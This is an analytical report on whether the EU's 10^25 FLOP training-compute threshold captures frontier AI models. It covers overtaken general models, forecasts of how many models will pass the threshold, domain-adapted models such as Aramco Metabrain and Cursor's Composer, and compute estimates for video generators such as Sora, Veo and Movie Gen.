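Two of the six used less than a tenth of the compute of the largest model known at the time. One of them, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, was among the best models then available, especially for programming. Anthropic released it a week after Grok-3. If it had come out two weeks earlier, its share would have been 68% instead of 7%. Its compute estimate is also uncertain, and the true share could be anywhere from 2% to 22%.

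Pangu Ultra is the only general model on the list that was clearly far behind in compute when it appeared. Inflection-2 used about 45% as much compute as GPT-4 Turbo, the largest model at the time, and Nemotron-4 used 36% as much as Gemini 1.0 Ultra. This comparison leaves out the five general models for which the researchers gave no compute figure.

### When compute and ability disagree

The example of Claude 3.7 Sonnet suggests that a model's share of the largest training run is a poor guide to whether it is behind the frontier. A capability index, which combines results from many tests into one score, allows a more direct check. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese news summary, gives some values from Anthropic's index, AECI. They don't include any of the three models above, but they include four others with compute figures.

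| Model | Compute (FLOP) | Anthropic's capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 3.8 × 10^25 | 127 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3.6 × 10^25 | 130 |
| GPT-4.5 | 6.4 × 10^25 | 137 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 3.4 × 10^25 | 140 |

Claude 3.7 Sonnet has the lowest compute estimate of the four but the highest score. Epoch AI estimated the other three models' compute from their test scores, so those estimates are bound to agree with the scores to some extent. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's estimate is instead based on what Anthropic said about the model's cost.

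OpenAI's reasoning models differ even more from what compute would suggest. GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text after its first stage of training. Yet o1 scores 142.5 on the index, more than 15 points above GPT-4o. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that pretraining loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model learns from rewards for good answers. A developer can therefore get a much stronger model from an old pretraining run by adding reinforcement learning.

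Scores of this kind can also show how far a model has fallen behind the frontier. On the similar Epoch Capabilities Index, Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 154 in November 2025, according to Epoch AI. A year later OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 169, according to *We need commitments for 25% compute for safety by 205 ECI points* (ptd, 2026). Five points on this index used to correspond to a doubling in the length of task that a model could complete, according to the same post. Anthropic's scale may not match Epoch's exactly, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score of 140 would put it far behind GPT-6 Astra, although it led in early 2025 and its training compute has not changed since.

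Anthropic's newest models are the best evidence that training compute is a weak measure of whether a model is behind the frontier. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) relays a disclosure from Anthropic that most of the Claude models released in 2026 used no more than 10^26 FLOP, including post-training, and that many used considerably less. These models include some that advanced the frontier. Each used at most a fifth of the compute of Grok 4, which xAI had released the year before. Some may have used less than a tenth, and a rule based only on that ratio would class them with Pangu Ultra.

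### Why a fixed line keeps adding older models

Epoch AI estimates that the training compute of frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. This gives a rough idea of how long a model stays near the front. Suppose a model starts with a share s of the largest run's compute, and the largest run then grows fivefold each year. The model falls below a tenth after t years, where

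t = ln(10s) / ln(5)

A model that starts level with the largest run (s = 1) takes 1.4 years. A model at half the largest run's compute takes exactly one year, and one at a fifth takes about five months. Real progress is less smooth than the formula assumes. The formula gives Inflection-2 about 11 months, but it lasted 15 because the largest known training compute barely increased during 2024. Grok-3 then used nine times as much.

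A model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP stays in the count after larger models overtake it. The range between the EU's 10^25 threshold and a tenth of the largest training run is also widening. This range did not exist when the largest run was below 10^26 FLOP. With Grok 4, it extends from 10^25 to 5 × 10^25. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) puts leading frontier models at roughly 10^27 FLOP. If that is right, the range extends to 10^26 and includes every model with a figure on Epoch AI's list except Grok-3 and Claude Opus 4.

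New models enter the range too, because training at this scale is getting cheaper. Epoch AI projects that the computing speed a dollar buys will grow by a factor of about 1.3 each year. At that rate, a training run that costs $30 million today would cost about $14 million in three years. A developer with no hope of matching the leaders could then afford one, but its model would be behind the frontier from the start, as Nemotron-4 nearly was.

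### The forecasts and what happened by late 2026

In *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (April 2025), Iyngkarran Kumar and Sam Manning estimated this growth, starting from the world's total supply of computing for AI. One source suggested that the supply would grow by a factor of 3.4 a year, and the historical record suggested 6.3. They gave the first figure three times the weight of the second, for an average of about 4.1.

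Next they assumed developers would spend 40% of this compute on training models for release in 2025 and 2026, and 30% in 2027 and 2028. To divide it among models of different sizes, they used the pattern from 2017 to 2023. In 2023, models within a factor of ten of the largest used about 90% of all training compute, and the next tenfold band used about 9%. They assumed the largest run in any year would use between 5% and 50% of the total. The program then drew models at random from each size band until it had used up the compute, and repeated this 1,000 times.

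The table gives median results, with 90% intervals in brackets. The first two results columns are running totals, while the last counts only that year's new releases.

| Year | Total above 10^25 FLOP | Total above 10^26 FLOP | New models within a factor of ten of the largest run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 45 (32–64) | 7 (3–11) | 14 (7–25) |
| 2026 | 77 (51–119) | 24 (12–38) | 15 (6–29) |
| 2027 | 117 (76–201) | 47 (27–81) | 16 (7–31) |
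| 2028 | 165 (103–306) | 81 (45–148) | 15 (7–35) |

Subtracting each year's median projected total from the next shows that a growing share of new models above 10^25 FLOP would be well behind the frontier at release. The total rises by 32 in 2026, and only about 15 of those models would be within a factor of ten of the largest training run. In 2028 it rises by 48, again with about 15 that close, so roughly two-thirds of the new models would use less than a tenth of the largest run's compute. Subtracting medians is crude, but the share behind the frontier grows because the threshold is fixed while the largest runs keep getting larger.

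The forecast fits the early data well. It gives 23 models above 10^25 FLOP at the end of 2024, and Epoch AI had found 24. The midpoint between its medians for 2024 and 2025 is 34, and Epoch AI had identified 33 models by mid-2025. Kumar and Manning also ran their method on 2020 to 2023, and the true counts were always within its 90% intervals, but this is a fairly weak test because they had fitted the method to data from the same years. They warn that their medians are probably too low because their database covers only notable models and leaves out many others.

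Epoch AI projected about 30 models above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027. It extended the trends in the size of the largest training run and the number of notable models per year, and assumed that compute would be distributed among those models roughly as it has been historically. The same method gave 80 models by 2028 and 235 by 2030, with 61 in the cautious scenario for 2030 and 528 in the aggressive one. When Epoch AI tested the method on data up to 2022, its predictions for 2024 were off by five models on average.

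The two groups thus expected 24 and about 30 models above 10^26 FLOP by the end of 2026. Published estimates put only three models above that level. Three would reach the bottom of Kumar and Manning's interval for 2025, but the bottom of their interval for 2026 is 12.

Other such models may exist without a published compute figure. Ritchie (2026), in *AI leaders say they want to be transparent*, explains that Our World in Data's chart of training compute lacks half of the models, including almost every leading model of the past year, because researchers cannot estimate their compute even roughly. Forecasts of the number of models above 10^25 FLOP have the same problem, so nobody outside the companies and a few regulators can check the expected total of 77.

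Anthropic's disclosure suggests that the 10^26 forecasts were also too high. Both were based on the assumption that compute near the frontier would keep growing roughly as before, but Anthropic, a leading developer, then released most of its 2026 models at or below 10^26 FLOP. Some others were probably above it. In a reply to backslashN, the commenter Vladimir Nesov guesses that Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models used more than 10^26 FLOP, and that Claude Opus 5.5 probably did too. A handful of such models at each large company could still add up to a dozen, but a total of 24 or 30 looks less likely than it did in 2025.

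### A line that moves with the frontier

Kumar and Manning also consider replacing the fixed threshold with one tied to the largest training run so far. A regulator could look up the largest existing model every three months and apply the rule to any new model trained with at least a tenth of its compute. In their forecast, this would cover 14 to 16 new models a year through 2028. A threshold of about a third of the largest run would cover six to eight.

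On 1 January 2025, for example, the largest known model had been trained with 5.0 × 10^25 FLOP, so the threshold for the first quarter would have been 5 × 10^24. Claude 3.7 Sonnet would have exceeded it, even though Grok-3 came out a week earlier. On 1 April the threshold would have risen to 4.6 × 10^25. Llama 4 Behemoth and the two Claude 4 models would still have exceeded it, but Pangu Ultra would not.

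Those results look sensible, but a single company's decision would have raised the line ninefold, and a very large run does not always produce a much better model. GPT-4.5 has the highest compute estimate of any OpenAI model on Epoch AI's list, yet many people found it disappointing, as Transformer notes. A company that trains one huge but unremarkable model could release its competitors from the rule. Developers would also struggle to plan, because their duties would depend on the size of a rival's training run, which is usually secret. The regulator would at least have to publish the current line.

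Ranking models by training compute would avoid some of these problems. Epoch AI already does this for research, and in September 2025 it applied the label "frontier" to models that were among the ten largest by compute when released. An outlier can take only one of the ten places. But a ranking still requires compute figures for all the leading models, and it leaves out strong models that needed little compute.

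Erben and colleagues recommended in 2025 keeping a fixed threshold but raising it to 10^26 FLOP. This would exclude nearly all the overtaken models, but also most of the Claude models of 2026, including some that advanced the frontier. The recommendation made sense while a developer needed ever more compute to stay in front, but Anthropic's disclosure is a serious problem for it. The 10^25 threshold probably covers most of the impressive models, along with many that are no longer impressive.

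### Needless burden or lasting danger

The complaint about overtaken models has recently become louder in the United States, where a draft federal bill would also use 10²⁵ FLOP as a threshold. David Sacks, a former Trump administration adviser, attacked the bill in October 2026 in a post headed "Is 10²⁵ FLOPs Still the Frontier?". He said that Anthropic had written it and that it would eventually "sweep in most of Silicon Valley", according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). In November, EconoTimes reports, he added that large companies can absorb the cost of safety rules more easily than small ones, so the rules could protect the companies they were meant to restrain.

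So far, few small companies have come near 10^25 FLOP. Epoch AI's 33 models come from 12 developers, most of them among the richest companies in the world. The smaller ones, such as Inflection AI and Mistral AI, had each raised hundreds of millions of dollars or more. Sacks's argument is stronger for the future, because falling costs will let more companies train at this scale. If the duties stay the same, each of those companies will have to evaluate and report on a model that may be weaker than ones anyone can download.

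The opposite view starts from the fact that a model does not become less capable when a better one appears. If a model could help someone plan a biological attack in 2024, it still can in 2026. This matters especially for models such as Nemotron-4 and Llama 3.1 405B, whose developers published the parameters. Anyone with a copy can keep it and train away its safeguards, and the developer cannot recall it. A criminal might well prefer an older model without restrictions to a newer one that refuses harmful requests and whose provider keeps records.

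Whether the rule should still cover a model that newer ones have overtaken depends on the kind of risk lawmakers had in mind. The EU defines high-impact capabilities relative to the most advanced models. Inflection-2 stopped meeting that definition long ago, so it is now wrong to presume that it qualifies because of its training compute. If the concern is a particular harm, such as help with weapons, the right test is whether the model can give that help, regardless of how it compares with newer models.

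The second standard, absolute danger, does not justify the fixed threshold either. If Inflection-2 were dangerous in this sense, Phi-4 probably would be too, since it scores better with a twelfth of the compute. Keeping overtaken models under the rule would then miss equally dangerous models trained with less compute. It would still make sense as a precaution for models that nobody has tested thoroughly, which was the original purpose of a compute filter. But once a model has been in public use for two or three years, regulators have much better evidence than its training compute. Kumar and Manning suggest lighter duties for less risky models instead of exempting them, which would suit overtaken models well. A provider could submit its test results once and report again only if it changed the model substantially.

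## Aramco Metabrain and models adapted to one field

Aramco Metabrain is the only language model on Epoch AI's list built for a single industry. Aramco presented it in March 2024 at LEAP, a technology conference in Riyadh. It looks like the clearest case of a text model that a compute rule covers unintentionally, although its training compute may not exceed 10^25 FLOP and the model may not be very narrow.

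### What Aramco built

Middle East AI News' *World's largest industrial LLM revealed!* reports that Metabrain had 250 billion parameters at launch and was trained on 7 trillion tokens of public and internal data. In his *LEAP24* speech, Aramco's chief executive, Nasser (2024), said that Metabrain was helping to analyse drilling plans, geological data and the time and cost of past wells, and to recommend options for new ones. He also expected it to forecast prices and markets for refined products. He acknowledged that generative AI has risks, and said that a model of Aramco's own would reduce them.

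In a company video from later in 2024, Aramco presented Metabrain as a tool for its own operators, technicians and engineers. Aramco's head of technology, Al-Khowaiter (2026), said in *Remarks by Ahmad O. Al-Khowaiter at LEAP 2026* that tens of thousands of employees now use the company's in-house language models, but did not mention Metabrain by name.

It is unclear how much Aramco used the 250-billion-parameter version. A year after the launch, Al-Khowaiter (2025) said in *Remarks by Ahmad O. Al-Khowaiter at LEAP 2025* that the business was using a 70-billion-parameter Metabrain model. A one-trillion-parameter version, which Aramco had promised for the end of 2024, was still in development.

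### A margin of 5%

Epoch AI applied the 6 × N × D shortcut to the announced size and data:

6 × (2.5 × 10^11) × (7 × 10^12) = 1.05 × 10^25 FLOP

The list rounds this up to 1.1 × 10^25, which makes the margin look twice as wide as it is. Metabrain would fall below 10^25 FLOP if it had fewer than about 238 billion parameters or was trained on fewer than about 6.7 trillion tokens. Both announced figures are round numbers, and "7 trillion" could easily be 6.5 trillion rounded up.

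| Assumption | Training compute (FLOP) | Side of the line |
|---|---|---|
| 250 billion parameters, 7 trillion tokens (as announced) | 1.05 × 10^25 | Above |
| 250 billion parameters, 6.5 trillion tokens | 9.8 × 10^24 | Below |
| 250 billion parameters, 7.5 trillion tokens | 1.13 × 10^25 | Above |
| 70 billion parameters, 7 trillion tokens | 2.9 × 10^24 | Below |
| 1 trillion parameters, 7 trillion tokens | 4.2 × 10^25 | Above |

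The last two rows assume that Aramco trained its other versions on the same data, which it has not said. All five rows assume a dense model. If Metabrain is a mixture of experts, the total could be several times lower. Fine-tuning after the main run would raise the total a little.

Even a developer with full records may be unable to measure training compute precisely. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) allow an estimate that the provider believes is accurate to within 30%. For Metabrain, the range would be 7.4 × 10^24 to 1.4 × 10^25 FLOP.

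### Company records or public text?

Accounts of Metabrain's training data conflict. Aramco's press release (2024) called the model "based on 90 years of accumulated company data". AGBI's *Aramco launches world’s first industrial AI model* (2024) also reports 7 trillion data points gathered over the company's history, but Middle East AI News mentions public data too.

Most of the text probably came from outside Aramco, which favours the version with public data. At about three-quarters of a word per token, 7 trillion tokens is roughly 5.25 trillion words, or 10.5 billion pages of 500 words each. Aramco's staff would have had to write about 320,000 pages a day for 90 years, and they worked on paper for most of that time.

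Sensor readings could fill the gap, since Aramco's facilities produce 10 billion data points a day, enough to reach 7 trillion in under two years. But a model trained mostly on pressures and temperatures would be an odd choice for reading drilling plans. In 2025 Aramco also introduced MetaBrain for Plants, a separate model for sensor data, which Al-Khowaiter described as working on time series from the company's operations.

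Metabrain was most likely a general language model with company data added, so its abilities were probably broad even though its domain was narrow. The European Commission treats training on a broad range of natural language as a sign that a model is general-purpose. Under its guidelines, a model that can only transcribe speech is not general-purpose, even if it was trained with 10^24 FLOP. Metabrain's planned uses ranged from choosing wells to explaining geopolitics, which makes it much closer to a general-purpose model.

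### Why there is only one

Most developers of coding, medical, legal and scientific language models start from a general model and train it further on material from their field. Training from scratch would mean teaching a new model the grammar, common knowledge and reasoning that existing models already have.

Aramco's American subsidiary also financed a model of this kind, the Energy LLM, which is described in *Curiosity Meets Comprehension*, an article in the petroleum engineering magazine JPT. The software company i2k Connect fine-tuned the model from Meta's Llama 3.3 on technical papers from the Society of Petroleum Engineers. The partners signed the contract in October 2024 and had a first version by January 2025, with sizes from 1 billion to 70 billion parameters.

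JPT gives no figure for the added compute, but the largest version is very unlikely to be above 10^25 FLOP. Llama 3 70B, an earlier Meta model of the same size, was trained with 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP. If Llama 3.3 used about as much, i2k Connect would have needed another 3.7 × 10^24 FLOP to reach 10^25. That is enough to train a model of this size on nearly 9 trillion tokens, more than Aramco announced for the whole of Metabrain.

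Adapting a model can also take more compute than training the base model did. In March 2026 Cursor, which makes a programming tool, released Composer 2, a model for software engineering. Users found signs that it was built on Kimi K2.5, a general model from the Chinese company Moonshot, and Cursor confirmed this. According to eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* (2026), a Cursor executive said that only about a quarter of the final model's compute came from the base, so Cursor added roughly three times as much compute as the base had used.

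Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes how Cursor used the added compute. Cursor first continued Kimi K2.5's pretraining on mostly code, then used reinforcement learning on programming tasks inside a copy of its product. On Cursor's own test of real programming work, Composer 2 scored 61.3, up from 36.0 for Kimi K2.5. Anthropic's Opus 4.6 scored 58.2 and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 scored 63.9.

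Composer 2 could itself be above the EU's line of 10^25 FLOP. Its base model, Kimi K2.5, uses 32 billion parameters per token, so each training token takes about 1.9 × 10^11 FLOP. For illustration, if Moonshot trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens, as DeepSeek did with the similar model behind R1, the base took 2.8 × 10^24 FLOP. Composer 2 would then have taken about 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP in total, assuming the base accounts for 25% of it. If the base's share was 30%, the total drops to 9.5 × 10^24, which is below the line.

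The Decoder reports that 85% of the compute for the later Composer 2.5 went to Cursor's additional training. With the same base model, the total would be about 1.9 × 10^25 FLOP, including 1.6 × 10^25 from Cursor's training.

### The one-third rule

Epoch AI leaves fine-tuned versions off its list partly because it expected EU regulators not to treat them separately unless they significantly changed the base model's risk. The European Commission's July 2025 guidelines broadly took that approach. A company that modifies someone else's general-purpose model becomes the provider of a new one only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission's indicative test is whether the modification used more than a third of the original model's training compute.

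Training Llama 3.1 405B took 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. One third of that is about 1.3 × 10^25, so a modification large enough to meet the one-third threshold would by itself exceed the EU's systemic-risk line of 10^25. It would require training the 405-billion-parameter model on some 5.2 trillion additional tokens. A law firm that fine-tuned the model on its case files would add perhaps 1% to the original compute, far below the one-third threshold.

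If a modifier cannot know or estimate the original model's training compute, the guidelines substitute a legal threshold for it. If the original model has systemic risk, the modifier becomes a provider by using more than a third of 10^25 FLOP, or 3.3 × 10^24. For other general-purpose models, the limit is a third of 10^23 FLOP, or 3.3 × 10^22. For a model as large as Llama 3.1 405B, this substitution would make the limit almost four times lower, but Meta has published enough information for anyone to calculate the original compute.

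A company that passes the test by modifying a systemic-risk model takes on the full systemic-risk duties. If the base is an ordinary general-purpose model, the new provider's paperwork mostly covers the modification. But the base model's compute still counts towards the new model's total, so the new model can exceed 10^25 FLOP even if the base model did not.

This leaves a small gap in which a modified model can exceed 10^25 FLOP without any company counting as the provider of a model above that threshold. Alibaba's Qwen2.5 72B took 7.9 × 10^24 FLOP to train. If another company added 2.2 × 10^24, the total would be just over the threshold, but the addition would be only 28% of the original compute. That company would not be a provider under the one-third test, and Alibaba's original model is below the threshold. The same could happen with any base model trained with between 7.5 × 10^24 and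 10^25 FLOP. The test is only indicative and the guidelines are not binding, so the Commission could still treat such a modification as significant.

In 2025 the European Commission thought that few modifications would meet the test and called it primarily forward-looking. The Commission says in its questions and answers on the guidelines that companies become providers by modifying a model "only in exceptional circumstances". Eight months after the guidelines came out, Cursor released a model with about nine times as much added compute as the test requires.

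If Composer 2 is above 10^25 FLOP and on the EU market, the rule would cover a specialised model. It would be hard to call that over-inclusion, because Composer 2 is close to the best general models at programming, and the skills needed to fix software overlap heavily with those needed to break into it.

### Counting training runs or counting products

The number of specialised language models that exceed 10^25 FLOP depends on how the compute used to train their base models is counted. The table uses the illustrative figures for Cursor's models and adds a hypothetical legal model, made by giving Llama 3.1 405B 1% extra training.

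| Model | New compute (FLOP) | Inherited compute (FLOP) | Total (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aramco Metabrain | 1.05 × 10^25 | None, if trained from scratch | 1.05 × 10^25 |
| Energy LLM, 70 billion parameters | Unknown, probably small | About 6.3 × 10^24 | Probably below 10^25 |
| Composer 2 | 8.5 × 10^24 | 2.8 × 10^24 | 1.1 × 10^25 |
| Composer 2.5 | 1.6 × 10^25 | 2.8 × 10^24 | 1.9 × 10^25 |
| Imaginary legal model | 3.8 × 10^23 | 3.8 × 10^25 | 3.8 × 10^25 |

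If only new compute counts, two models exceed 10^25 FLOP, Metabrain and Composer 2.5. Composer 2 also qualifies if total compute counts, but only for models that pass the one-third test or have no outside base. If inherited compute counts for every model, the legal model qualifies too, as does every other adaptation of a base above 10^25 FLOP. Ten firms could then add ten specialised models to the count by each adapting Llama 3.1 405B, while increasing the compute actually used by only 10%.

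The last method could count an alarming number of models as "narrow models above 10^25 FLOP" even though they had hardly any narrow training. It would also be of little use for identifying who has to comply, because nearly all the firms adapting these models would fail the one-third test and so have no obligations as providers.

The choice affects general models too. The European Commission treats everything a provider does to its own model after the large pretraining run as part of the same model's lifecycle. Under that rule, if OpenAI built o1 and o3 on GPT-4o, Epoch AI's list would have 27 general models instead of 29.

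The Decoder's *Cursor announces its own AI model, a new Git platform* reports that Cursor has since begun training a model from scratch, with ten to twenty times the compute of its earlier ones. That would put the model far above 10^25 FLOP by any method of counting. But Cursor also intends it to work beyond coding, so the company's largest training run may not produce a specialised model.

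## Sora and Veo: video generators

Sora, Veo 2 and Veo 3 are the only models on Epoch AI's list whose main output is not text. OpenAI demonstrated Sora in February 2024 and released it that December. OpenAI's *Sora System Card* says the model takes text, images or video and generates a new clip of up to 20 seconds. Google DeepMind released Veo 2 in December 2024 and Veo 3, which adds sound, in May 2025.

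Neither company disclosed these models' training compute, and Epoch AI gives no figure for any of them. Epoch AI included them because of an inference from a fourth video model, Meta's Movie Gen. One premise of that inference looks wrong, and another is doubtful for Sora.

### The inference from Movie Gen

Video generators have no standard tests like those for language models, so researchers cannot estimate their compute from scores. Epoch AI instead compared them with Movie Gen, which Meta presented in October 2024. The reasoning went as follows:

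1. Movie Gen's training compute was slightly under 10^25 FLOP.
2. Sora and Veo 2 made better videos, judging by leaderboards and by tests of which videos people prefer.
3. OpenAI and Google DeepMind had more computing hardware available.
4. Sora and Veo 2 therefore probably used more compute than Movie Gen, which would put them above the line.

Epoch AI gives the same justification for Veo 3. It also used Movie Gen to rule out other models, reasoning that a video generator with worse results released within a year of Movie Gen had probably used less compute.

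The argument depends on Movie Gen's training compute being close to 10^25 FLOP. If Movie Gen used 9 × 10^24 FLOP, a model that used slightly more could exceed 10^25. If it used far less, even a model that used twice as much could be well below the threshold.

### How much compute Movie Gen used

Meta's *Movie Gen* (2024) describes the training of its video model in detail. The model has 30 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on roughly 100 million videos and a billion images, using up to 6,144 H100 chips. *Compute-intensive models*, a public table whose entries closely match Epoch AI's figures, applies the 6 × N × D shortcut to this recipe and gets 1.65 × 10^24 FLOP, about a sixth of the 10^25 threshold.

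The shortcut requires a token count, and each video token covers a small area of the picture over a short time. Meta first compresses each clip eightfold in height, width and time, then groups the result into two-by-two squares, each of which is one token. A clip of 256 frames, each 768 pixels square, becomes 48 × 48 tokens at each of 32 time steps, or 73,728 tokens in total.

With sequences this long, the shortcut misses a lot because it leaves out most of the attention computation. A fuller estimate is:

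FLOP per token ≈ 6N + 12 × L × d × s

Here L is the number of layers (48), d is the width of each layer (6,144) and s is the number of tokens in the clip. In each layer, comparing one token with s others takes about 2 × d × s operations, and combining the results takes about the same number. The backward pass brings the total to 12 × d × s per layer. For the longest clips, the attention term is 2.6 × 10^11, compared with 1.8 × 10^11 for the 6N term. Movie Gen compares every part of a clip with every other part, so attention takes roughly twice as much computation as it would in a language model, where each token is compared only with earlier text.

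| Training stage | Samples | Tokens per sample | Shortcut (FLOP) | Attention (FLOP) | Total (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small images | 1.94 billion | 256 | 8.9 × 10^22 | Under 10^21 | 9.0 × 10^22 |
| Small videos | 395 million | 8,192 | 5.8 × 10^23 | 9 × 10^22 | 6.8 × 10^23 |
| Larger videos | 74 million | 73,728 | 9.8 × 10^23 | 1.4 × 10^24 | 2.4 × 10^24 |
| All stages | | | 1.65 × 10^24 | 1.5 × 10^24 | 3.2 × 10^24 |

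This puts Movie Gen at about a third of 10^25 FLOP. The estimate is a little high because some clips were shorter, and a little low because it omits fine-tuning and some smaller helper models. At 40% of top speed, 6,144 H100s would take about 15 days to perform 3.2 × 10^24 FLOP and about 48 days to reach 10^25. Both are plausible lengths for a training run, so the number of chips alone can't show which total is right. But Meta also published how many samples the model saw, and those numbers support the lower figure. Epoch AI does not show a calculation behind "slightly under".

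So Sora would have needed about three times Movie Gen's compute to cross the line, not just a bit more.

### What viewers preferred

Evaluators in Meta's own tests preferred Movie Gen to Sora on overall quality, which contradicts the premise that Sora was better. They compared pairs of videos, and Movie Gen's net win rate (its percentage of wins minus its percentage of losses) was 8.2 points, equivalent to winning about 54% of comparisons if there are no ties. The margin is between one and two standard deviations, and Meta calls it moderate.

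Meta had an interest in the result, and because Sora was not yet available, it could use only the clips that OpenAI had chosen to publish. To compensate, Meta picked one of five Movie Gen attempts for each prompt. The version of Sora that OpenAI released two months later may have been better, and the leaderboards Epoch AI consulted may reflect that version. Veo 2 came out too late for Meta's tests, so the results don't count against it.

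Even a clear preference would be weak evidence about compute. Meta ran the same kind of comparison between different versions of its own model:

| Comparison | Net win rate on overall quality |
|---|---|
| Movie Gen against Sora | 8.2 |
| Movie Gen against Kling 1.5 | 3.9 |
| After fine-tuning, against before | 34.7 |
| Llama-style design, against a standard video design | 18.6 |
| Newer training objective, against an older one | 16.5 |
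| 15,600 training steps, against 10,200 | 16.0 |
| 37,000 training steps, against 26,400 | 0.4 |

Meta used only 512 chips to fine-tune on a small set of hand-picked videos, yet this changed viewers' preferences about four times as much as the gap between Movie Gen and Sora. Changing the design or the training objective also had large effects in tests on a smaller model with everything else held constant. Extra training helped a lot early in the final stage, but later, 40% more steps made almost no difference. A rival with better data or a better design could therefore have beaten Movie Gen with less compute.

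Training compute still matters for video models. As Movie Gen trained, its prediction error fell and evaluators mostly preferred the later versions. Meta also found that the best model size for a given amount of compute was close to what Llama 3's scaling law predicts. OpenAI's *Sora 2 is here* (2025) credits scaled-up pre-training compute for some of the original Sora's abilities, such as keeping track of objects that pass out of view. This suggests that Sora was a large model for its time, but a large video model in early 2024 could easily have used only 3 × 10^24 FLOP.

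### What the hardware shows

By mid-2024, OpenAI had enough chips to train a model with 10^25 FLOP. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4.5 trained on 40,000 to 100,000 H100s, at least six times as many as Meta used for Movie Gen. Ten thousand H100s could reach 10^25 FLOP in a month at 40% of their top speed.

But OpenAI probably began training GPT-4.5 on that cluster in May 2024, three months after it first showed Sora, and the chips used for that training would not have been available for video. OpenAI had enough hardware to train a video model above 10^25 FLOP, but that doesn't prove it did.

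The case for exceeding 10^25 FLOP is stronger for Google's Veo 2 and Veo 3 than for Sora. Both came later, when large chip clusters were more common, and Meta's results don't contradict the claim that they were better. Veo 3 is the most likely of the three to exceed the threshold, but it came out seven months after Movie Gen, so better methods could explain part of its lead.

### Kling and Seedance

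Epoch AI noted that two Chinese video generators performed very well but left them off the list: Kling, from the video-app company Kuaishou, and Seedance, from TikTok's owner ByteDance. Based on the hardware it thought their developers had, it judged that both were probably trained with less than 10^25 FLOP, but it put them among the 22 models it could not rule out.

This makes sense for Kling if Kuaishou had far fewer chips than OpenAI, although Kling's results were hardly worse than Sora's. In Meta's tests, Kling 1.5 matched Movie Gen on overall quality and beat it on amount of motion, but Movie Gen's videos were more consistent and realistic.

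The treatment of Seedance is harder to explain. ByteDance was one of the seven companies that Epoch AI searched first, and it trained its chatbot Doubao-pro with well over 10^25 FLOP, so it could also have trained a video model above that threshold. If high quality and ample hardware are enough to include Sora, they should probably be enough to include Seedance. Otherwise, Sora should be in the uncertain group too.

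Moving Sora there would leave two video generators on the list, while adding Seedance would make four.

### Why there are no image generators

For images, Epoch AI used Stable Diffusion 3 as its comparison model, whose reported training compute is below 10^23 FLOP, less than a hundredth of the EU's threshold. Worse image models released within a year of it probably used less. Better models existed by mid-2025, but some came from companies that lacked the resources for a 10^25 FLOP training run. Recraft V3, for example, was near the top of the image rankings, although its developer is a fairly small start-up.

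This argument is more convincing than the one for video because the gap to 10^25 FLOP is much larger. An image model could use 50 times as much compute as Stable Diffusion 3 and still be below the threshold. Recraft's success also shows that a developer could compete with the leading image models without an enormous training run, though a richer company may still have carried one out.

Training on images also takes much less compute than training on video. In Movie Gen's format, a 768-pixel image is 2,304 tokens, and a full clip at the same size has 32 times as many. Training Meta's model on nearly two billion small images took about 9 × 10^22 FLOP, less than 3% of its total. A model of the same size would have to train on about 23 billion 768-pixel images to reach 10^25 FLOP.

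Meta could have exceeded 10^25 FLOP by training the model on nearly four times as many of the larger video clips. If the clips had been longer, it would have needed fewer of them. Doubling a clip's length doubles the number of tokens, and each token must be compared with twice as many others, so the training compute per clip more than triples. A developer who wants longer and sharper videos therefore has a reason to use much more compute even if the model gets no bigger.

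### Sora's closure and newer video models

In September 2025, OpenAI released Sora 2, which generates video with dialogue and sound effects. *Sam Altman deleted TikTok because he could not stop scrolling* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI shut Sora down in March 2026 because it used too much compute. The product became unavailable on 26 April. The Information's *OpenAI's Plan To Revive Sora* describes the closure as part of wider cuts to "side projects" that needed many servers, and reports that Google and xAI kept working on video.

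This does not prove that Sora's training compute was huge, because much of the cost of a video service comes from generating videos for users, which does not count as training. Movie Gen, for example, builds a clip in 50 steps, and its method normally runs the model twice per step. A full-length clip therefore takes about 1.1 × 10^18 FLOP. Generating about three million clips, which a popular app could do in days, would use as much compute as the model's entire training.

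Epoch AI's list predates Sora 2, so it doesn't cover that model or later versions of Veo, Kling and Seedance. The newer models do more than the older ones. Seedance, for example, now accepts text, images, audio and video, according to Sacra's *Sora lost to Google and ByteDance*, which argues that video is becoming a business for companies that can afford very large compute bills. If that is right, more video models will probably exceed 10^25 FLOP, but they will come from a few companies that already have chatbots above that threshold.

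### World models

Some developers want video models to predict how a scene will change, not just make attractive clips. Models that do this are called world models. Google DeepMind's Genie models, for example, generate scenes that a user can move around in. OpenAI's *Sora 2 System Card* calls Sora 2 a step toward models that simulate the physical world more accurately. In its launch announcement, OpenAI says such models will be critical for training AI that understands the physical world.

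In January 2025, Nvidia released Cosmos, a world model for developers of robots and self-driving cars. *Compute-intensive models* estimates that the whole family of Cosmos models took 3.1 × 10^25 FLOP to train, assuming that Nvidia used 10,000 H100s for three months at 40% of their top speed. It assigns a fifth of this, 6.2 × 10^24 FLOP, to a video model with 14 billion parameters.

The one-fifth share is an assumption. If the true share was a third, that model alone would be just above 10^25 FLOP, the EU's threshold. If it was a fifth, Nvidia may have used three times that much compute on world models without any one model exceeding the threshold.

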